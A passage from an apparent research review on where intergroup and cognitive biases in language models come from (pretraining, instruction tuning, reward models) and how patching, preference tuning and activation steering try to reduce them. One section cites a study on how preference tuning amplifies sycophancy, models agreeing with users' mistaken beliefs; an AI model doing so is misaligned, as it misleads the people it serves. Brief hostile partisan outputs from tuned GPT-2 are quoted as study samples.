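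Training on partisan tweets raised the pooled odds ratio for ingroup solidarity from 1.86 to 4.61, and the one for outgroup hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. Hu and colleagues describe the increase in hostility as roughly fivefold, but the odds ratio rose by a factor of about 3.6. A GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", while one trained on Democratic tweets described "them" as "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

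After the extra training, both "We are" and "They are" sentences were less likely to be positive. The solidarity ratio rose because the drop was larger for the "They are" sentences. Some of the increase in hostility probably comes from a change of subject, as with the political personas, because "they" in partisan tweets usually means the other party.

To find out which sentences mattered, Hu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 seven times, once on all the tweets and six times with some removed. Those six runs left out half or all of the positive "we" sentences, half or all of the negative "they" sentences, or half or all of both. Leaving out half made little difference. Leaving out all of one kind reduced the bias further, and leaving out all of both brought it back to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, with an odds ratio for solidarity close to 1.

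This is direct evidence that training text can change how a model writes about groups. However, Hu and colleagues used sentiment both to choose which sentences to remove (with VADER) and to measure the result (with RoBERTa). A model that imitates its training text will write fewer negative sentences about "them" if that text contains none. The experiment can't show whether such a model would also treat an outgroup more fairly in another task, such as dividing points.

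It also used an old model with only 124 million parameters, and the tweets came at the very end of training, where they may have had more influence than if they had been mixed into pretraining. None of the seven runs removed an equal number of other sentences as a control, so some of the drop could come from having fewer tweets to learn from.

### Small models trained from scratch

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) included that control in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, though they measured a different bias. They trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words of text, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. One training run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 hours for BERT, an older model that theirs resemble.

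The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. The pairs cover race, religion, gender and other traits.

About 3.4% of the sentences in the collection were toxic or hateful. Removing them clearly lowered the stereotype score and slightly harmed the model's language skills. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed those skills about as much but lowered the score less, so the loss of text doesn't fully explain the lower score after removing toxic ones. Trhlik and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning, which lowered the score surprisingly little. They suggest that the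 rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases. It's also possible that a model learns much the same stereotype from a polite sentence as from a rude one.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same kind of score through the training of larger models. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, most of the increase in the score came in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. Later training, including instruction and preference tuning, changed the overall score very little.

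They suspected that a model learns stereotypes the way it learns any other pattern of words. To check, they estimated how strongly the training text links the words in each sentence, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(both words together) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))].

This measure is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often than that. From early in pretraining, models preferred the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words scored higher on this measure in the training text. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for word frequency and sentence length, which rules out some simpler explanations.

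Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 one-billion-parameter models trained with the same settings on different text. The differences were modest and hard to predict. In one test, models trained on two separate web collections preferred the stereotype in 61.0% and 61.9% of the pairs, while a model trained on a mixture of the two did so in 63.5%. In another test, keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

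Some of these differences may be due to chance. Scores on the second test varied by 3.9 points among ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The quality filter's effect is no larger than this variation.

Biases could still come from training data, even though changing the data hardly changed the bias here. The 25 collections consisted largely of similar web text, in which the same stereotypes are probably common, and nobody had designed them to exclude stereotypes. Choosing different web pages is a much weaker intervention than deleting every hateful sentence.

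### Cognitive biases before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on three cognitive biases. One was the certainty effect. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If u is the value a person puts on an amount of money, and nothing is worth 0, choosing the $4,000 gamble makes sense in the first case when

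0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

and in the second when

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

The second condition is the first divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice a person should choose the same amount both times, however cautious they are.

Another was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The control prompts replace "diamonds" and "gems" with invented words.

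The bias score here is the share of treatment prompts in which the model gives the answer of interest, minus the share of control prompts in which it does. For example, a model that chooses a $3,000 option in 90% of prompts when that option is certain and 70% when it is risky scores 0.20.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
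| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 (also tuned on human feedback) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction-tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base version. Results were mixed for the third bias, the decoy effect, where adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between the other two. The GPT-3 comparison is the weakest because OpenAI has not published everything that changed between those models.

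A base model can score near zero on a bias test because it is unbiased or because it can't do the task. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, regardless of its content, and a model that ignores the content of the options can't be biased by it. To test whether base models scored low because they couldn't do the task, Itzhak and colleagues added a few unrelated examples to the prompt, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the models how to answer.

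The base models' scores stayed low, except that Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about as high as Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. In that case at least, the base model seems to have already had the bias and only needed to learn the format to show it.

Tuning doesn't always make such biases stronger. Kraishan cites a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

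### Swapping the instruction data

If tuned models are more biased than base models, the bias might come from the examples used in tuning. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets. OLMo-7B's developers had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5-11B's developers had used Flan, which covers more than a thousand short language tasks.

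They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which made 12 tuned models. To save money, they used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones. They then scored the models on 32 biases, most of them from Malberg and colleagues' test set.

Belief bias on valid arguments gives the clearest result. These are the scores before tuning, and the averages over three seeds afterwards:

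| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither model leaned much before tuning. Afterwards OLMo leaned one way and T5 the other, almost regardless of which dataset they were tuned on. Tuning brought the bias out, and the base model determined its direction. This is a favourable example, though, because Itzhak and colleagues chose this bias knowing that the two original tuned models differed on it.

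To compare models on all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases are close together. The points should group by base model if the biases come mainly from pretraining, and by tuning dataset if they come mainly from the tuning examples.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model it is

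(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

where a is the model's average distance to others in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. An average near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
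| By tuning dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chosen by an algorithm | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by base model fitted better than grouping them by dataset, and as well as the groups an algorithm found without information about the models' training. When the researchers used a score for each scenario instead of one per bias, grouping by base model again fitted better than grouping by dataset (0.066 against 0.034), and the algorithm's groups matched the base models with only two exceptions.

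Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that pretraining has a larger effect than the dataset, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models that shared a base model were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models that shared a dataset were about 4% closer. Most of the variation between models therefore came from something other than the base model or the dataset.

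Much of the variation in ingroup scores came from the random seed. On Malberg and colleagues' ingroup test, the three T5 models tuned on Flan with different seeds scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Averaged over seeds, OLMo scored 0.14 with Tulu-2 and 0.31 with Flan, while T5 scored 0.49 with Tulu-2 and 0.19 with Flan, so neither the base model nor the dataset predicts the scores well. The finding about pretraining describes the 32 biases taken together and may not hold for intergroup bias alone.

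"Pretraining" also covers more than the training text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design, and T5 learned by filling in gaps in text, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could have shaped their biases.

As a further check, Itzhak and colleagues tested six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using full tuning instead of LoRA. Each model was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These two base models are much more alike in size and design than the first pair. Grouping by base model again fitted better than grouping by dataset, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. This makes it less likely that the first result came only from LoRA or from the unusual design of T5. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the split by base model would score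 highest by chance one time in ten.

The two papers by Itzhak and colleagues can both be right. The earlier one shows that tuning can raise a bias score, and the later one shows that models with the same pretraining tend to end up with similar patterns of bias. It is less certain that the bias already existed in the base model. Itzhak and colleagues call it latent, but except in cases such as Mistral's certainty effect, they infer it from how the models behave after tuning.

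### Base models also shape the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's evaluations. Developers usually make it by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model keeps some of that language model's leanings.

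They tested ten leading reward models, each developed from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. Reward models developed from Llama gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those developed from Gemma gave relatively high rewards to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same human choices, and their top answers were "Freedom" and "Love", respectively. The Llama and Gemma base models showed the same difference.

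Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. It largely disappeared with about 100,000 or more pairs of answers, but reward models developed from Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models kept a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's training method may preserve more of the original model.

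These are differences in values, so they don't show that reward models inherit anchoring or a preference for "us". They do show a way for pretraining to influence a model twice. In theory, reward-based tuning turns the base model's probabilities into new ones by the rule

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%, and the reward doubles the weight of "love". The weights become 1.2 and 0.4, so the tuned model answers "love" 75% of the time. If the developer made the reward model from the same base model, one leaning has influenced both parts of the calculation.

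### How tuning can move the biases in opposite directions

Chat models mostly wrote about "us" and "them" in more similar tones than base models did, though a change of prompt could explain part of this. Hu and colleagues also compared three model families before and after instruction tuning alone. The tuned models showed less outgroup hostility but not significantly less ingroup solidarity. Some of them, including BLOOMZ, could complete the bare prompt, so the change of prompt probably affected this comparison less.

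The same kind of training increased the certainty effect and belief bias, and probably produced the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas. The mathematics of preference tuning allows for both. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied when tuning makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their result depends on whether agreeing answers get a higher average reward than other answers. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, the tuning rule above implies that a small amount of tuning changes its frequency by about

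β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it),

where p is how often the feature appears in the base model's answers. Suppose that β is 0.25, that 20% of a model's sentences about "them" are hostile, and that hostility lowers the reward by 1. The hostile share falls by 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04, to about 16%. If half of the model's estimates follow an irrelevant number, and those estimates happen to get 0.4 more reward because they sound confident, their share rises to about 52.5%.

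Nobody has measured whether raters reward anchored or framed answers in this way. The closest evidence concerns agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three collections of human choices were somewhat more agreeable on average. But ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. If the same is true of cognitive biases, raters' preferences would explain only part of the increase.

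Preference tuning may also leave a bias largely unchanged if the preferred and rejected answers both show it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions in models' answers during tuning. Instruction tuning had a large and early effect. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference tuning on a standard dataset usually changed opinions less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position. When the researchers created pairs of answers that took opposing positions, preference tuning could change the models' opinions.

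This could explain why intergroup bias and cognitive bias respond differently to tuning. Raters can choose a polite answer over an insult, but if an irrelevant number has influenced both answers equally, choosing between them does not train the model to avoid anchoring.

Instruction data seems to matter a great deal in Bhatia and colleagues' study and very little in the swapping experiment, probably because the two studies measured different things. Chatbot conversations often discuss immigration directly, but Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few examples that teach a model how to treat an irrelevant number.

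Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide some support for this. They tuned models on survey answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in 11 different proportions. On questions the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance, so a dataset with mostly Democratic answers produced an even larger Democratic majority in the model's answers. On questions it didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction but less. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

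Balanced data did not always remove a model's existing political leaning. A second round of instruction tuning on equal numbers of answers from each party brought Liu and colleagues' models close to balance. Direct preference optimisation on equally balanced data left them near where they had started, and moving a strongly partisan model back to the middle took a clear majority of answers from the other party. A bias from an earlier stage may therefore survive if a developer balances only the preference data.

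Tuned models also give more consistent answers, which could make a bias easier to detect. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well base and tuned versions of the same models estimate people's perspectives. The tuned versions' answers varied much less but had a larger average error. The paper describes this as soft evidence, because it didn't vary the tuning method while keeping the pretraining fixed.

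### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody has yet trained several large models from scratch on deliberately different text, tuned them all in the same way, and measured both intergroup and cognitive bias. Itzhak and colleagues considered training the same model on different text but rejected it as too costly. Yahia and colleagues came closest by comparing 25 matched models, but they used small models and tested only for stereotypes.

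Those 25 models are public, and the "We are" and "They are" test only requires a model to finish a sentence, so someone could run it on them now. Cognitive biases would be harder to test, because small base models often fail to give usable answers to multiple-choice questions.

To test where anchoring comes from, researchers could train one model on a collection that leaves out haggling and other writing that records anchored judgments, and another on a collection that leaves out the same amount of unrelated text. If both models anchored equally, the human examples probably weren't the cause. This experiment would miss biases that don't come from training text, such as those Wu and colleagues' models formed from early luck in the hiring game.

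## Where the biases sit inside a model and how they can be reduced

Researchers can look for a bias inside a finished model even when they don't know which training text produced it. If a few identifiable parts were responsible, a developer could change those and leave the rest alone. So far, changing the parts that researchers have found has tended to damage the model's other abilities. Researchers have mostly evaluated the training methods with the largest reported effects using tests that resemble the training.

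### Tracing a bias through a model's connections

GPT-2 and Llama are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token separately. Each component sends its output, a list of numbers, to components further up the stack. Researchers call each of these connections an edge. Prama and colleagues (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 542,257 in Llama-3 8B.

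Edge attribution patching estimates how much each connection contributes to a bias. The idea behind it is a simple experiment:

1. Give the model a prompt, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and record the signals inside it and the sentiment of the likely next words.
2. Do the same with a matched prompt that differs in one respect, such as "abc" in place of "liberals".
3. Run the first prompt again, but make one connection carry its signal from the second prompt.
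4. Measure how much the sentiment of the predicted next word changes.

Prama and colleagues measured sentiment with the labMT word list, counting words rated above 6 as positive and words rated below 4 as negative. They added up the probabilities of each kind among the model's most likely next tokens. The score is

L = average over prompts of (probability of positive words − probability of negative words).

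If positive words have a total probability of 35% and negative ones 10%, the score for that prompt is 0.25.

Repeating the third step for every connection in Llama-3 8B would take more than half a million runs per prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once:

change in L ≈ |(signal from second prompt − signal from first prompt) · slope of L|.

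The slope is how much L changes for a small change in the signal, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the signal is a single number that changes from 2 to 5 and the slope is −0.01, the estimated effect is 0.03. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for all the connections.

The estimates are rough. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model, they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice the measured size. The formula assumes the effect grows in a straight line, but some of the effects Syed and colleagues examined levelled off. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a later version that gives more faithful results by integrating the slopes. Prama and colleagues used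 the simpler formula.

### Which connections matter

The prompts combined 165 identities with four sentence openings. The 300 highest-scoring connections were mostly in the middle and late layers. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, they peaked around layers 8 and 9. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, most were between layers 16 and 23. Llama-3 8B had a wider spread, with one cluster in layers 14 to 23 and another near the end.

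This map may not show where the models separate "us" from "them". The main analysis compared each prompt with one that replaced the identity but kept the pronoun, so a high score means a connection responds to the difference between "liberals" and "abc". Prama and colleagues also tried swapping "we" for "they", which tests group bias more directly. They preferred the identity swap because it let a small set of connections reproduce the full model's score somewhat better. Even so, the top 30 connections alone reproduced only about 14% to 39% of that score.

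They also compared the top 300 connections for "we" prompts with the top 300 for "they" prompts. The two sets shared 76% of their connections in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 7B and 33% in Llama-3 8B. Two random sets of 300 would share less than 1%, so even Llama-3 8B handles both kinds of prompt partly through the same connections.

Model size can't fully explain the falling overlap, though larger models may treat "we" and "they" more separately. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, but their overlaps differ by 18 points. Three hundred connections also make up 0.9% of the total in GPT-2 Small and only 0.06% in the Llamas, so the comparison covers a much smaller share of the larger models. Prama and colleagues warn against inferring a general law from four models with different designs and training data.

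### A bias score that points the wrong way

The scores before any patching raise a more basic problem. These are the values of L for the two kinds of prompt:

| Model | "We" prompts | "They" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.293 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.267 |

A higher score means more positive words, so all four models predicted slightly more positive next words for "they" than for "we". Prama and colleagues label the second column "outgroup negativity" and don't explain why its scores are higher. The researchers might have reversed the sign for "they" prompts, but they also write that a lower outgroup score means stronger negative sentiment, which fits the original definition of the score.

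By contrast, the 30-token continuations were happier after "we", so the next word and the longer text seem to give different results. This matters because the search for connections used only the next word.

### Patching the connections

Prama and colleagues tested the estimates by replacing the signals on the top 1% of connections with those from the matched prompt. They did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen active connections. Their tests of general ability included HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

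| Model | Fall in bias score, top 1% | Fall in bias score, random | Fall in HellaSwag, top 1% | Fall in HellaSwag, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

The top connections clearly affected the score more than random ones did, so the method does find connections that matter to the score. But most of the score remained even in Llama-3, and patching 10% of the connections instead of 1% did not lower it further. Prama and colleagues also report that removing the top 5% in GPT-2 Small cuts an attribution score by at least 90%. This is weak evidence that the bias is concentrated in those connections, because they were chosen using attribution. Patching the same share lowered the measured bias score by only 5.7%.

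Patching severely damaged general ability. Llama-3's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose by about 101,000 on ordinary text. Guessing evenly among all of Llama-3's tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the patched model's predictions were little better than chance. Some of the perplexity figures may contain errors, since the increases for three different models end in the same digits (24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63).

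Prama and colleagues conclude that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language processing. The random control only partly supports this, because patching random connections did about as much damage. Corrupting 1% of the connections seems to break these models wherever those connections are. The fall in the bias score is also hard to interpret, since L measures how positive the next word is. If patching made the predictions after both "we" and "they" less positive, L would fall even if the gap between the two stayed the same.

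An earlier paper, *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025), shows that the same method can reduce nationality bias without heavy damage to the model. It used prompts such as "Afghan people are so". In Llama-2, patching 3,000 connections lowered the bias by 35.4% for one sentence form, with almost no loss on two language tasks. For another form it fell by only 9.2%, and in GPT-2 Large it rose by 8.9%.

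The two phrasings differed only in the opening words "As expected", but their most important connections hardly overlapped. A developer who patched the connections for one phrasing would therefore miss most of those that matter for the other.

### Training a model to prefer neutral judgments

Prama and colleagues (2025) tried to change the model's behaviour without first locating the bias. Their method, ION (ingroup–outgroup neutralization), starts with "We are" and "They are" sentences that models wrote as conservatives, as liberals or with no persona. GPT-4.1 scored each sentence for us-versus-them bias on the 0 to 100 scale the researchers had used to compare chat models, and the researchers kept the sentences that scored above a threshold. GPT-4.1 then wrote a biased judgment and a neutral one for each of 3,000 sentences.

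Instruction tuning taught the model to answer each sentence with the neutral judgment, and direct preference optimisation taught it to prefer that judgment to the biased one. ION uses both. These are GPT-4.1's average scores for LLaMA-7B without a persona:

| Treatment | "We are" | "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Instruction tuning | 37.2 | 28.5 |
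| Direct preference optimisation | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| ION | 22.6 | 18.4 |

ION lowered the two scores by 65% and 76%. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, they fell by between 52% and 69%. Prama and colleagues describe this as reducing "sentiment divergence" by up to 69%, but that number matches the fall in GPT-4.1's score for "We are" sentences in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. It doesn't appear to measure sentiment.

GPT-4.1 selected the training sentences, wrote the answers for the model to imitate, and graded the result on the same scale it had used for the selection. A model that learned to write what GPT-4.1 rates as neutral would therefore get low scores even if other readers noticed little difference. The earlier check of GPT-4.1 against human scores covered only the original chat models' sentences. Ratings from people who didn't know which sentences were written before ION and which after would be much stronger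 evidence.

The labMT list gives a partly independent check. On this list, the gap in happiness between "We are" and "They are" sentences was 0.05 points after ION, against a reported 0.47 before. But 0.47 is also the figure for the five chat models in the first part of the study, and only one of those, Gemma 2, was trained with ION, so the before and after figures don't seem to cover the same models.

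Some of the change may come from the model writing about different subjects. After ION, typical words in the "We are" sentences included "family-owned", "services" and "announce", and typical words in the "They are" sentences included "cute" and "popular". A model that writes about family businesses and cute things will get a low score for group bias, whether or not it would treat an outgroup more fairly.

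Comparing ION with ordinary further training would also help. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) notes that such studies commonly use the original model as the baseline, so they can't separate the effect of the debiased data from that of fine-tuning itself. Prama and colleagues later trained models on Shakespeare for their study of connections. Scoring those models' sentences would show how much of ION's effect unrelated training can produce.

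### Steering away from cognitive biases

CogBias, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, comes with a remedy that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Activation steering alters the signals while the model runs. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts with the same task, one encouraging the model to rely on a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. They averaged the model's internal signals for each kind and took the difference, v. During use, they subtract it from the signals h at a chosen layer:

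new h = h − α × v,

where α sets the strength.

A simple classifier could use the signals to tell the two kinds of prompt apart with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the biases internally. But they acknowledge that in their first version of the test, the classifier reached nearly perfect accuracy just by detecting an extra instruction. The improved version gives both prompts similar instructions, but one recommends the shortcut and the other rejects it, so the classifier may be detecting that advice rather than a bias in the model's own judgment.

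Steering Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B lowered the share of biased answers by 26–32%. The reductions were similar for all four kinds of bias in the benchmark: judgment biases such as anchoring, sensitivity to the order of two texts, stereotyped answers, and a preference for the first option in opinion questions.

Random directions worked almost as well as learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113, on a scale from 0 to 1. The random directions did better in three of the eight combinations of model and bias, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant, although Huang and colleagues write that the learned directions consistently did better. Disturbing the model in almost any direction seems to reduce these scores.

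A direction learned for one kind of bias worked about as well on the others, and it also worked on new question templates. If random directions work too, that could explain both results. The directions for Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated (average cosine similarity 0.01), and classifiers trained on one model performed at chance on the other, so a developer would need to derive a separate direction for each model.

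Huang and colleagues report that steering hardly affected Llama's general ability on 25 benchmarks, but they ran those benchmarks at a much weaker steering setting than the one that produced the main result. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points at the benchmark settings.

| Kind of bias | Llama: strength for main result | Llama: strength in ability tests | Llama: change in ability | Qwen: change in ability |
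|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −19.0 |
| Order of texts | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 | −10.8 |
| Stereotypes | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| First option | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

Steering reduced Llama's biases by only 5–9% at a strength of 0.1, so the large reduction and the preserved ability came from different settings. Qwen's two large losses came at strengths of 2.2 and 1.8, and its score on one set of medical questions fell by about 50 points.

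In an early trial with ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?", accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. In the same round of trials, strengths of 3 to 5 brought Llama's bias scores to zero. A model that can no longer answer questions may score as unbiased because it doesn't give the biased answer either.

Plain instructions sometimes worked better and took far fewer resources. Telling models to think carefully and use only objective facts greatly reduced their tendency to choose the first option. On the ingroup items from Malberg and colleagues' test set, the share of answers that matched the control answer rose from 44.7% to 51.7%. But on items testing the preference for smaller, sooner rewards, that share fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. As with the remedies for anchoring, a developer would have to check each bias separately.

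### Side effects on other biases

Reducing one bias can make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models, targeting one kind of bias at a time, such as race or religion. Two methods removed a bias direction from the model's signals, one edited its weights and one used an instruction in the prompt. The researchers then measured both the targeted bias and the other kinds.

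Their test, StereoSet, follows a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with a stereotyped continuation, one that goes against the stereotype and an unrelated one. As in Trhlik and colleagues' test, a stereotype score of 50 means no overall preference for the stereotyped version. The coherence score is the percentage of items where the model prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the unrelated one. A combined score is

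coherence × (the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus it) ÷ 50.

Suppose a treatment moves the stereotype score from 60 to the ideal 50 but lowers coherence from 90 to 70. The combined score falls from 72 to 70, so by this measure the treatment makes the model slightly worse.

Chand and colleagues found that the methods sometimes reduced the targeted bias but frequently increased other biases or lowered coherence. The evidence on religion is the least precise because the test has only 78 items on religion, so each one moves the score by more than a point.

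Debiasing can also have helpful side effects. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found that training against gender and race bias also shifted the scores for nationality and religion, and it counts these shifts as improvements. But the overall score of one small model, TinyBERT, fell from 58.2 to 46.2, where 50 is neutral and a lower score means a preference for sentences that contradict stereotypes. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Chand and colleagues, because the methods differed and the models were older and smaller than most of those in their study.

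### New tests, further training and accurate statements

The best evidence that a remedy works comes from tests that differ from its training. ION's main results use the same two sentence openings and the same judge as its training data. Steering passed a test on new templates, but a random disturbance might have passed it too. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) offers better evidence. Its method, BiasUnlearn, was trained on one set of examples and lowered stereotype scores on two separate benchmarks, while changing coherence by at most 1.42 points.

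That still tests which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. *BiasEdit* (2025), which introduced the weight-editing method that Chand and colleagues used, acknowledges the same limitation and calls for tests on generated text. *BiasEdit* reports little or no harm to language ability, but the BiasUnlearn study found a significant loss of coherence in every model it edited with BiasEdit. Each paper favours its own method, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

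None of these results shows that a remedy lasts. Patching looks especially fragile because further training can move the important connections, so a developer would have to find them again after every update. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top connections for "we" prompts, but Llama-2 kept 2%. Chandna and colleagues also found that training on Shakespeare changed the important connections, though they write that it left the bias unchanged.

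ION changes the weights, so it needs no extra steps while the model runs, but later training can change those weights again. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) warn in *RobustDebias* that fine-tuning on data for a particular task can amplify the biases in that data. Their method reduces bias during fine-tuning, which makes sense if most developers adapt a model before using it. The obvious way to test whether ION's effect lasts is to train a treated model further on ordinary text and repeat the "We are" and "They are" test.

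The least studied of the three questions is whether a remedy leaves accurate statements about groups intact. Suppose a model writes "They are under investigation for taking bribes" about a party that really is under investigation. ION trains models to replace hostile judgments with neutral ones, and its published test doesn't check whether a true criticism like this one survives. A target of 50% on a stereotype test has a similar weakness, because it treats every preference between two statements as a fault, even if one of them is usually true.

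*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) adjusts models toward an explicitly chosen target, either equal shares for each group or real-world shares. DistilBERT, a small model, averaged 0.79 on a set of language tasks before adjustment, 0.79 with equal shares, and 0.80 with real-world shares. Because these scores are nearly the same, tests of general ability can't show whether a model still describes groups accurately.

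The stereotype questions in CogBias could provide a better check on steering. Some give too little information to answer, and the bias score for steering counts a definite answer to these as biased. Others add a sentence that states the answer. A model that replied "can't be determined" to every question would score as perfectly unbiased on the first kind but get the second kind wrong.
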